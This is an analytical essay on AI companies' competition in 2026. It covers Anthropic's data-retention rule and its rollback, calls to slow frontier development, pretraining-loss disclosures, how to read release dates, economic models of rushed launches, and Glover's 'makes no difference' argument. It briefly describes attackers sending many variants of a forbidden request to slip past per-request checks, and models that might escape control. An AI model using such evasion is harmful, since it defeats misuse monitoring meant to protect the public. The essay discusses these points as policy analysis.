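Anthropic's dispute with its business customers began with a safeguard that no major rival had. Many businesses use AI models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer discards each prompt and answer after processing them. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic made an exception for its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and kept prompts and answers for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. For instance, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work, and software that checks each version separately may miss the pattern.

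Anthropic's employees could read a conversation only if the system flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked them to, but the rule was still very unpopular. *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous adviser who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, would not expose its private questions to the model. Banks and law firms often have legal duties that make it hard to let an outside company store their clients' information.

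On 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The post noted that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. Customers would have known that this referred to Anthropic, though the post did not name it.

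Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic would soften its rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no data retention. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep the data on their own servers.

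| Arrangement | Where the data is stored | Can software look for patterns across requests? | Who receives the alerts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule | With Anthropic, or in the customer's cloud if it used Amazon or Google | Yes | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's temporary exception | Nowhere | No | Anthropic, but only for single requests |
| Anthropic's new system | In the customer's own cloud, if it wishes | Yes | The customer |
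| OpenAI's new system | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption key | Yes | The customer, with a brief signal to OpenAI |

### Customers or competition

Anthropic attributed the change to its customers. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it wrote that it had worked with more than 100 of them, and that many understood the rule's purpose but found it difficult to comply with. The post includes endorsements from several of these customers. Others have stressed commercial motives. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that Anthropic earned most of its revenue from businesses, was preparing to sell shares and had strong rivals. Forlini wrote that OpenAI "saw an opening" to win over the customers Anthropic had annoyed.

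The dates make it unlikely that OpenAI's post caused Anthropic to design the new system. Anthropic could not have consulted 100 companies and planned new storage with three cloud providers in the 13 days between the two announcements, and Bloomberg had the story one day after OpenAI's post. But Anthropic could have decided quickly on the temporary exception, which needed far less engineering. There is no public evidence of when it made that decision.

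But a bank's complaint has force because the bank can buy a similar model elsewhere, so pressure from customers is also competitive pressure. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if other developers did not adopt a similar one. That is strong evidence that competition mattered, since the company described the pressure before it gave way. OpenAI had exerted that pressure since June by not having such a rule.

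### Whether safety fell

The temporary exception probably did reduce safety a little. When Anthropic announced the new system, it said that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it was not enough. Yet eligible customers could use Fable that way for up to 12 weeks. They were mostly established companies with little reason to attack anyone, but Anthropic had also designed the rule to catch criminals using stolen company credentials, who would look like respectable customers. The exception did not cover Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, and nobody has publicly linked an attack to the exception.

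The permanent system is harder to judge. Software still examines a rolling window of requests for signs of serious misuse, but it alerts the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must find staff to deal with the alert. A large bank may do this better than Anthropic could, because it knows what its employees are supposed to be doing, but a careless company may ignore the alerts and a dishonest one will not investigate itself. OpenAI's system seems safer in this respect because OpenAI learns the type and severity of the problem and can act on it. Neither company had published an independent audit when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared.

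Anthropic's best defence is that a rule protects nobody if customers avoid it by going elsewhere. Suppose 100 businesses want a powerful model without retention, and the strict rule drives 60 of them to a rival that checks only single requests. Only 40 then have the fuller monitoring. If a more acceptable system keeps 90 of them, many more are monitored, even if each check is somewhat weaker. These numbers are invented, but the effect is plausible. It would justify the new system, but not removing retention before it was in place, when the customers who stayed were monitored no better than they would have been at a rival.

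The dispute may also have improved OpenAI's safeguards. Before August, its systems for zero-retention customers checked each interaction separately. Its new system also looks for patterns across interactions, which Anthropic had said was necessary, though OpenAI may have reached the same conclusion from its own experience of misuse. OpenAI also reserves the right in its developer documentation to make particular models ineligible for zero retention, which leaves room for stricter rules. By the end of the year, both companies had committed themselves to a kind of monitoring that only Anthropic had required in June, in a form that customers disliked less. Anthropic lowered its own standard in the process, but the outcome was well short of a race to the bottom.

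### The calls of September

Calls to slow the whole field had been growing since the summer. In June, Anthropic called on developers to slow or suspend their work, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it.

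On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released Astra, Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs seemed "absurd" to anyone who understood the stakes. In an essay called "An Alien Mind", he argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

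Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct but thought the details needed working through.

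The four men agreed on a direction, but they differed in what they promised and in what they asked of others.

- **Anthropic** promised one step whatever its rivals did, which was to give outside evaluators access like that of its employees. Amodei wanted the leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the American government and other democracies. He also thought that the American lead over China limited how far they could slow down.
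- **OpenAI** set fewer conditions than Anthropic. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said that his company did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He promised to admit evaluators too. He did not say how much OpenAI would slow down.
- **SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind** set out no conditions that day, and no commitments either. Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, so his support was a surprise, though he also had a business reason to be friendly. Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres, as Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, points out.

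Such statements can help in a Stag Hunt, but a company gives up almost nothing by making a public endorsement. The promise to admit evaluators was more valuable because outsiders can see whether a company keeps it.

The government was reluctant to give Amodei the help he wanted. On 8 September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The day after the essay, President Trump said that people were raising fears about things that "won't happen", and that "whoever wins AI wins". If a company promises to slow down once the government arranges a slowdown, it gives up little while the government refuses.

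### Sacks's answer

David Sacks chaired the president's council of advisers on science and technology and had been the White House's chief adviser on AI until March. Late on 12 September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, so if they did not want to build superintelligence they could agree not to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he opposed the companies' wish for the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to replace product liability with an approval process. He wrote that if they did not slow down voluntarily, people would know they were making another bid for regulatory capture.

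Sacks was right that each company could slow down by itself. OpenAI had just done so, and Altman conceded the point within days. Sacks's challenge also weakens any claim that a company has no choice until a law passes, because most of the measures the companies called urgent, such as better monitoring and longer tests, do not require a rival's consent.

His answer works less well for a long slowdown. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each company is free to hold back but still does better by rushing. Sacks's remedy was for the companies to agree not to build the technology. But that is the sort of agreement between competitors that antitrust law is meant to police, so they might need the exemption he refused. Sacks had also spent that Saturday drawing attention to the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. If he believed it, he was daring the companies to do something he thought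 would harm the country.

His preference for product liability is a more serious proposal, because liability can change companies' incentives to rush. Constantin notes that the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. But liability works through lawsuits after the harm, and a company cannot fully compensate the victims of a disaster if the damage far exceeds its wealth.

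### Training losses and a delayed model

In November both companies took steps that no law required. OpenAI's came first, on 22 November, when Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining losses of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and a lower loss means that the model predicts text better. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. He proposed that developers adopt common limits on metrics such as pretraining loss, and that each developer not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

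OpenAI's disclosure let the public see an acceleration that it could not otherwise have seen. Writing for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's average uncertainty about the next piece of text had been shrinking by about 2 per cent a year and was now shrinking by about 14 per cent a year. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for sharing the figures despite a real disadvantage to itself.

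Zarkesh, the former Anthropic engineer, feared that the company would find reasons to object to any such measure. He was partly wrong. On 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and wrote that he was "responding in kind". But he also listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes two problems that Anthropic raised: developers might shift effort to RL, which carries its own alignment risks, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

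The objection about RL is a good one, whatever Anthropic's motives. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from RL. A limit on pretraining alone would also not have directly affected the RL runs that OpenAI considered dangerous enough to pause in August. This suggests that developers need more than one measure, and Pachocki proposed using loss alongside others.

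On 30 November, between the two disclosures, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Johnson, the company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to safety projects. Customers could still buy all of Anthropic's existing models.

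Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had decided the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers were rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be about half the lead. The delay may set Anthropic back by less than that because its other research continues, and Lifland expected it to put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its share sale, too late to affect the price that the first investors paid.

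However, Anthropic had not made the delay conditional on its rivals' actions. In the same essay, Amodei still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He evidently thought this argument was compatible with a delay of several weeks.

The outside evaluators may matter more in the long run. They are to have offices, access badges and company laptops, so they can watch how a developer works as well as test its finished models. Their presence does not by itself slow development, but evaluators inside several companies could give each developer better evidence of whether its rivals are being careful. Until now, developers have had to rely on published results and rumour. Whether the evidence improves depends on the evaluators' independence, which Sacks questioned in the case of METR, and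 on how much the companies let them publish.

Employees put pressure on the companies too. Coxon and Zarkesh both objected to the race towards self-improving AI more than to the release of any one model. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed but publicly supported Coxon, writing that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in August that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without its pause. If he is right, competition for staff can encourage caution, because a developer that rushes may lose the people it needs to keep up.

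## What release dates can and cannot show

A launch date is often the only part of a release decision that outsiders can check, so people who suspect that a rival pressured a company into a release tend to start with the dates. The table compares the main cases from 2023 to 2026. In the last case, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent in completing tasks. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

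| Case | Rival's act | Developer's statement | Schedule known beforehand | Actual date | Known change in testing or safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Named no rival | None | Announced 6 February 2023, opened in March | Google overruled an unfavourable risk review |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot | None by Google, which had no public chatbot | The "race starts today" | None | 7 February 2023 | Ethics team cut; no dropped test known |
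| GPT-4o | Google's conference, set for 14 May 2024 | Only safety and readiness decide dates | Later in 2024, according to a lawsuit | 13 May 2024 | Main risk tests squeezed into about a week |
| o3-mini | DeepSeek's R1, 20 January 2025 | "We will pull up some releases" | Around the end of January | 31 January 2025 | None |
| o3 | Strong models from several rivals | Safety still has priority | Soon after o3-mini | 16 April 2025 | Testers had only days |
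| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | Rival was not the reason for that week | Later in December, according to a leak | 11 December 2025 | None |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Expected, not actual | A collective action problem | None | 24 February 2026 | Promise to pause withdrawn |
| Anthropic's Mythos-class models | None cited | Waited for stronger protections | None | Built by February 2026; partners had access from April; general release in June | Stronger cyber protections |
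| GPT-6 Astra | None cited | Could not rule out Critical cyber ability | None | 3 September 2026 | More monitoring and stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's data retention rule | OpenAI's privacy offer, 19 August 2026 | Customers found the rule difficult | None | 1 September 2026 | Some customers temporarily exempt |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None cited | Model fell short on safety | October, according to press reports | Held back on 28 September 2026 | Launch put off |

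o3-mini and o3 were the only models whose developer had published a rough release date in advance, and neither launched early. Every suspected case of an early launch depends on leaks, lawsuits or guesses about what the company would otherwise have done.

The cases in the table are also a biased sample. Journalists look for a rival's influence when two launches come close together, but hardly anyone records the occasions when a rival launched and a developer kept to its plan. We therefore cannot estimate from these cases how common rushed launches are.

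### How often launches coincide

Suppose a developer has three rivals, and each releases a model about every 60 days at random times. Together they average 3 × 14/60, or 0.7, releases per fortnight, so the chance that at least one fell in the fortnight before a given launch is 1 − e^(−0.7), about 50 per cent. If each rival instead released exactly every 60 days, the chance would be 1 − (46/60)³, about 55 per cent. With random timing, also counting the fortnight after the launch raises the chance to about 75 per cent.

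If two release dates would fall this close together half the time by chance, their closeness can at most double the odds that the rival was the cause. A reader who started out thinking there was a one-in-five chance of this (odds of 1 to 4) should end up at no more than one in three (odds of 1 to 2). Dates that match more closely are much stronger evidence. If OpenAI could have launched GPT-4o on any of 60 weekdays that spring, it had only a 1-in-60 chance of picking the day before Google's keynote by accident.

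Real intervals in 2026 were shorter than 60 days. OpenAI launched numbered models on at least eight dates between 5 February and 17 November, about one every 41 days. Three of those dates fell within seven weeks that autumn, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*. Anthropic launched numbered models on at least seven dates between 17 February and 9 November, about one every 44 days, counting limited releases. At these rates, a third company such as Google has a 48 per cent chance of seeing at least one launch in any fortnight from these two rivals alone. The eight-day gap between Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore almost no evidence that OpenAI was responding.

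The chance of a launch in any given fortnight depends heavily on which launches count. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* describes a list of 223 releases by ten developers, whose combined pace quadrupled in two years. At one release every four days, about 97 per cent of fortnights would include at least one. But for models that set a new benchmark record, the page gives a gap of about 28 days in July 2026, which lowers the chance to 39 per cent. Anyone who chooses the relevant rivals after seeing the dates can therefore nearly always find a launch close to the release in question.

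Launches also cluster. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Versions in the top quarter for capability averaged 0.54 a week. If they had arrived independently, about 42 per cent of weeks would have had at least one, but only 24 per cent did. Rivals reacting to each other would produce this pattern, but so would a single company releasing several versions on one day, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2.

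The same study found that Anthropic's median frontier launch came one week after a rival's, and treats this as partly a response to rivals. Other developers launched 22 frontier versions over roughly 116 weeks. If they had launched at random times, Anthropic's launches would typically have come three or four weeks after the most recent rival launch. The one-week median is based on only eight launches, however, so chance could explain the difference. With random timing, about a third of launches would fall in the same week as a rival's or the week after, and at least four out of eight would do so roughly one time in five.

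### Which date counts

Many models now have more than one release date. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cyber defenders on 30 September 2026, with paying customers to follow, according to DemandSphere. Evertune records that Google made it broadly available on 13 October, one day after Meta launched its first frontier-level models. Google's first release came 12 days before Meta's, so Google seems to be responding to Meta only if the second date is used.

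Release dates also differ by country. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI report, uses 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to examine how often European customers had to wait and whether regulation was the reason.

Companies can move an announcement much more easily than a launch, because they can bring a teaser forward in an hour without changing any safety tests. Google posted a teaser for its own AI tools minutes before OpenAI revealed GPT-4o, according to Business Insider's *Looks like Google tried to one-up OpenAI* (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI made a series of 12 daily announcements, only four of which included major product releases, according to Tech Trenches' *When Announcements Replace Innovation*. The series ended with a preview of o3, which customers could not yet use.

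### Better evidence

Some kinds of evidence say much more than closeness about whether a rival changed a developer's plans. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. A date that the developer announced before the rival acted. Nobody can rewrite it afterwards, and it settles whether the launch moved, though not why. Developers seldom give one. Some people resorted to numerology to guess when Astra would appear, according to Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026).
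2. Internal messages from the time, such as the recording of Microsoft's John Montgomery. These can reveal the reason for a decision, but managers may also talk up a rival to motivate their staff.
3. Testers' accounts. These are better evidence of what the tests left out than of why.
4. Tests cut short. A shortened test proves that safety work shrank, but a company may also cut tests to save money or impress investors.
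5. Features shipped unfinished. Companies often do this to get feedback from users, and the missing part may have nothing to do with safety.

The first two are strongest together, because one shows that the date moved and the other gives a reason. GPT-5.2 comes closest to having both, with a leaked plan and a memo.

The ranking would be different if the question were whether safety suffered. Shortened tests and testers' accounts would matter most, and the launch date may be irrelevant, since a company can launch early after completing every planned test or cut safety work without changing the date. Suppose a company plans to finish training on 1 March, test for six weeks and launch on 12 April. If training overruns by three weeks and the company keeps the date because a rival's conference is coming, it loses half its testing time, yet it can truthfully say that no rival changed its launch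 date. The time between a model's final version and its release would be more informative than the date, but developers seldom publish it.

### What economic models predict

Economists have studied when competing firms launch too early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, model two identical firms that can each launch an AI product in a first period or wait for a second. They make these assumptions:

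- Each product is unsafe with probability λ. The two risks are correlated, because AI companies build on similar methods.
- A safe product earns a firm 1 per period if it has the market to itself. An unsafe one costs the firm *L* in liability, and may cost society much more.
- A launch reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period.
- A firm that waits can test its product privately. The tests catch some share of unsafe products and never raise a false alarm.
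- A firm that launches a safe product first keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when its rival arrives.

The paper concentrates on cases where a first-period launch, taken by itself, loses money on average. If the tests are perfect, the firms would earn the most in total by waiting, since they would learn just as much without risking a disaster. But each is tempted to go first to win a larger market share. The gain from that larger share is the probability that both products are safe, multiplied by *k* − ½ and by the weight firms give to the second period.

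For example, suppose each product has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, liability is 10, and the firms weigh both periods equally. A firm that launches alone in the first period expects to lose 0.1 (0.9 − 1). If both launch, they split the market and the liability, so each expects to lose 0.05. With a correlation of one half, both products are safe with probability 0.855.

| Share the first firm keeps | Gain from going first | What the firms do |
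|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.04 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.09 | Both wait or both rush, depending on what each expects |
| 70% | 0.17 | Both rush, though both would earn more by waiting |

The product is equally dangerous in every row. At 60 per cent the firms are in a Stag Hunt, and at 70 per cent they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Choi and colleagues call the rush in the middle row "FOMO-driven", after the fear of missing out. They also find that a rush is more likely when the firms' technologies are more similar, because if one firm's product is safe, the other's probably is too, and the two will then have to share the market.

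Competition can also make firms wait. If their products carry similar risks and their tests are poor, a firm that holds back can learn about its own product by seeing whether its rival's causes harm. Each may then wait for the other to launch, even when they would earn more if both launched. In the main calculations, where liability equals the profit from a safe product, the firms go from launching too early to launching too little for their own profits as the probability of danger rises. When that probability is above about 73 per cent, neither firm launches early, with or without competition. If a disaster would do great harm to society, the public is usually better off when both wait.

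This makes dates harder to interpret. A firm that hurried to catch up may launch on the same day as one that had been waiting for its rival to try first. A firm can also launch early without a rival. In the same paper, a monopolist launches too readily if its liability is too small a part of the harm. If customers gain as much as the firm does, this happens whenever the total harm is more than twice the liability.

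Watching a rival's release is a useful experiment only if harm appears quickly and a firm can withdraw its product. Neither is true of an open-weight model that helps someone build a weapon two years after its release, so the theoretical model probably overstates how much AI developers could learn by watching each other.

Other models give conflicting results on whether competition makes firms launch too soon. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) finds that competing firms release before the best date for society. It also finds that a compulsory delay could backfire, because firms would race to announce their models and set their quality before the waiting period began. Zhang and colleagues find the reverse, that two competing firms release new versions less often than would be best. But their calculation counts buyers' gains and leaves out accidents, so it cannot show that faster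 releases are safe. When their model predicts a stable pattern, the firms take turns, launching one or two months apart if a release is cheap and five or six months apart if it is expensive. The cost of a release includes evaluation and safety work, so a company that cut those would launch more often.

### Other reasons for the same dates

A company may choose a release date to suit its investors. TensorFeed reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and closed a $65 billion funding round on 28 May 2026, then filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares to the public. Four days before the release, State of Brand's *The Arms Race Before the Bell* (2026) argued that technology companies always speed up their announcements ahead of a stock-market listing. The article is commentary, but the motive it describes is plausible. That motive is also hard to separate from rivalry, since investors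 compare a company with its competitors.

Conferences give companies another reason to launch on a particular day, but a company may still hold a model back. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026, the day of its annual developer conference. The day before, it had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, even though launching it at the conference or soon after would have brought the most publicity.

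Holidays also affect release dates. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes a burst of launches in February 2026 to the Lunar New Year, when Chinese people spend more time online. It describes several Western releases, including GPT-5.3-Codex, as following the Chinese ones. But launches that are close together can easily be mistaken for a sequence. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, 11 days before Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, which comes first on the paper's list of Chinese launches.

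Companies also have a reason to avoid a rival's release date. *Racing to Release* (2026) studied modified versions of open models on Hugging Face and found that versions released sooner got more recognition from other users, but versions released alongside many competitors got less. These are correlations among mostly small projects, and a large company with a famous product may worry less about releasing alongside competitors.

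Competition may speed up every launch without this showing in the release dates. On OpenRouter, the median frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the share that such models lost. A developer in that position has a reason to hurry all the time, whether or not a rival has just launched a model. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so the pressure is probably weaker on developers selling to large businesses with long contracts.

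A single rival launch may matter less than companies suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's revenue share fell by about 23 per cent on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared, and by about 21 per cent in four-week periods when none did. The comparison is rough because periods without a comparable launch were rare and mostly involved models far from the frontier. Still, a company that blames a particular launch for its haste should be able to show that, had it waited, its older model would have lost more revenue share than it was already losing.

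## Whether the argument can justify any release

Even if a developer proved that a rival had made it hurry, it would still have to show that hurrying was right. The usual argument is that someone less careful will build the dangerous model anyway, so the world is no worse off, and may be safer, if a careful company builds it first. Critics object that a company could defend almost any release this way.

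### An argument that anyone can use

A company can nearly always find a less careful rival or predict that one will appear. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American spy agencies in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that does most mental work at least as well as people.) One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

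Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of AI races, calls the story of a Chinese and American race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". China's most comprehensive plan for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power for a single project. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the actual race to AGI as mainly between American companies. "Fiction" is too strong a word for Chinese companies, since the heads of several, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI. Still, an American developer usually has closer rivals than the Chinese state.

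People who use the argument rarely say what level of risk would make them stop. When the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the military to adopt more AI, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Lawfare. That may be true of a slightly unreliable system for sorting supplies, but without a limit on how imperfect the alignment can be, the same reasoning would also justify using a system that nobody could control.

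The least careful developer can use the argument as easily as the most careful. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, and a Chinese developer could now cite the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to justify its own releases. Each company also decides for itself whether it is more responsible than its rivals, and a company that needs its rivals to look reckless, as Zarkesh thought Anthropic did, is a poor judge of that.

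The threat of a rival can also support opposite policies. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip exports, while the chipmaker Nvidia calls the restrictions "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. In its comments on President Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also singles out copyright as an area where companies argue that regulation would make America lose the race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the general view that states should minimise any rule that might slow their own developers. Some of these proposals may be good, but the existence of a rival does little to show which ones are.

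Acting on the argument can also create the pressure that a company cites. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of racing, which include an incentive to cut corners on safety, and the risks of talking about a race. There is a little evidence that the talk does harm by itself. The first line of Trump's plan declared that the United States was in a race for "global dominance in AI". At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could provoke China into racing by speeding up to beat it.

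### Racing and reasons to race

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questions whether a rival's speed is a reason to hurry at all. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she points out that many people racing does not mean that racing is in their interest. She imagines cities racing to bring in wooden horses before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. In her analogy, a city has no reason to want the biggest horse just because another city has pulled one in.

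Her point applies to the payoff tables in the opening section. In both, a developer whose rival is hasty gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful, so the rival's haste is enough to make rushing worthwhile. But those numbers are assumptions. If a second dangerous model would greatly add to the danger, the payoff from rushing too might be 0, and the developer should hold back whatever its rival did. This possibility is most serious for models that might escape control. Grace notes in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023) that one side can win an ordinary arms race, whereas the AI might win this one.

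Grace also objects that people who assume their rivals are committed to racing give up on coordinating with them. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes the same habit among advocates of racing, who commonly claim that China would race whatever America did and conclude that diplomacy is not worth trying. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she argued that trying to prevent dangerous systems from being built at all deserves at least some consideration, alongside trying to build a safer one first.

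### Glover's weapons scientist

People made this excuse long before AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His example is a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if his country did no such research, but knows that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Like critics of AI companies, Glover saw a danger that people could use this excuse to defend almost any wrong. He pointed out that there will always be somebody willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

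He judged actions by their consequences, so he did not reject the excuse. Instead, he distinguished the claim that an act makes little difference from the claim that it makes none.

Glover answers the claim that one person's contribution makes little difference with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village of 100 people. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the plates are just as empty as before. Glover concludes that someone whose contribution is too small to notice is still responsible for a fraction of the total harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

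If 20 launches each bring dangerous AI forward by four and a half days, nobody could measure the effect of any one launch, but together they leave the world three months less to prepare. Each developer is responsible for its share of that loss, so it cannot excuse a launch merely because its own contribution is small. Anthropic's 2024 competitor clause came close to allowing that excuse.

The claim that refusing would make no difference is harder to answer. Many people would ask the scientist what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this objection fails, because the proper question is what would happen if every scientist who would otherwise be replaced took the job, and that would also change nothing. A country that disarmed because it would be good if all countries disarmed might be destroyed. If he is right, critics cannot defeat the competitor argument just by showing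 that every developer could use it.

They do better with what he calls side effects. The scientist could do useful research instead. His refusal might slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, whereas a rejected applicant would not. If he takes the job and campaigns against such jobs, he will look like a hypocrite. Glover concedes that an obscure scientist's refusal may change very little, but thinks a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A frontier developer is in Russell's position. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra, governments, rivals and newspapers noticed.

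The side effects most relevant to AI are spirals, in which one act makes others of the same kind more likely. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. A hurried launch starts a spiral if it makes a rival hurry, and its developer has then made a difference even if its own model did no harm.

If the act still makes no difference after all this, Glover accepts the excuse. He is critical of people who protect their own moral purity at others' expense. He discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a visitor to a South American town finds soldiers about to shoot 20 captives. If the visitor agrees to shoot one himself, the other 19 will go free. Glover thinks a visitor who refused in order to preserve his integrity would give too much weight to his own virtue.

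This is probably the best philosophical support for a careful company that builds a dangerous technology to keep a worse company from taking the lead. But the visitor knows what will happen if he refuses, whereas a developer has to guess what its rivals would do if it held back. The developer's decision to compete may also make its rivals behave worse, while the visitor's agreement does not lead the soldiers to take more captives.

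Glover ends with the awkward suggestion that the excuse should sometimes stay secret, even where it is sound. *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College summary for ethics students, explains the worry that people would use false versions of it to rationalise terrible behaviour. Secrecy would be a bad solution for AI companies, because nobody outside could tell a sound use from a false one. But the worry is reasonable, because companies have published the argument in policies that every competitor can read.

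### Where the two sides part

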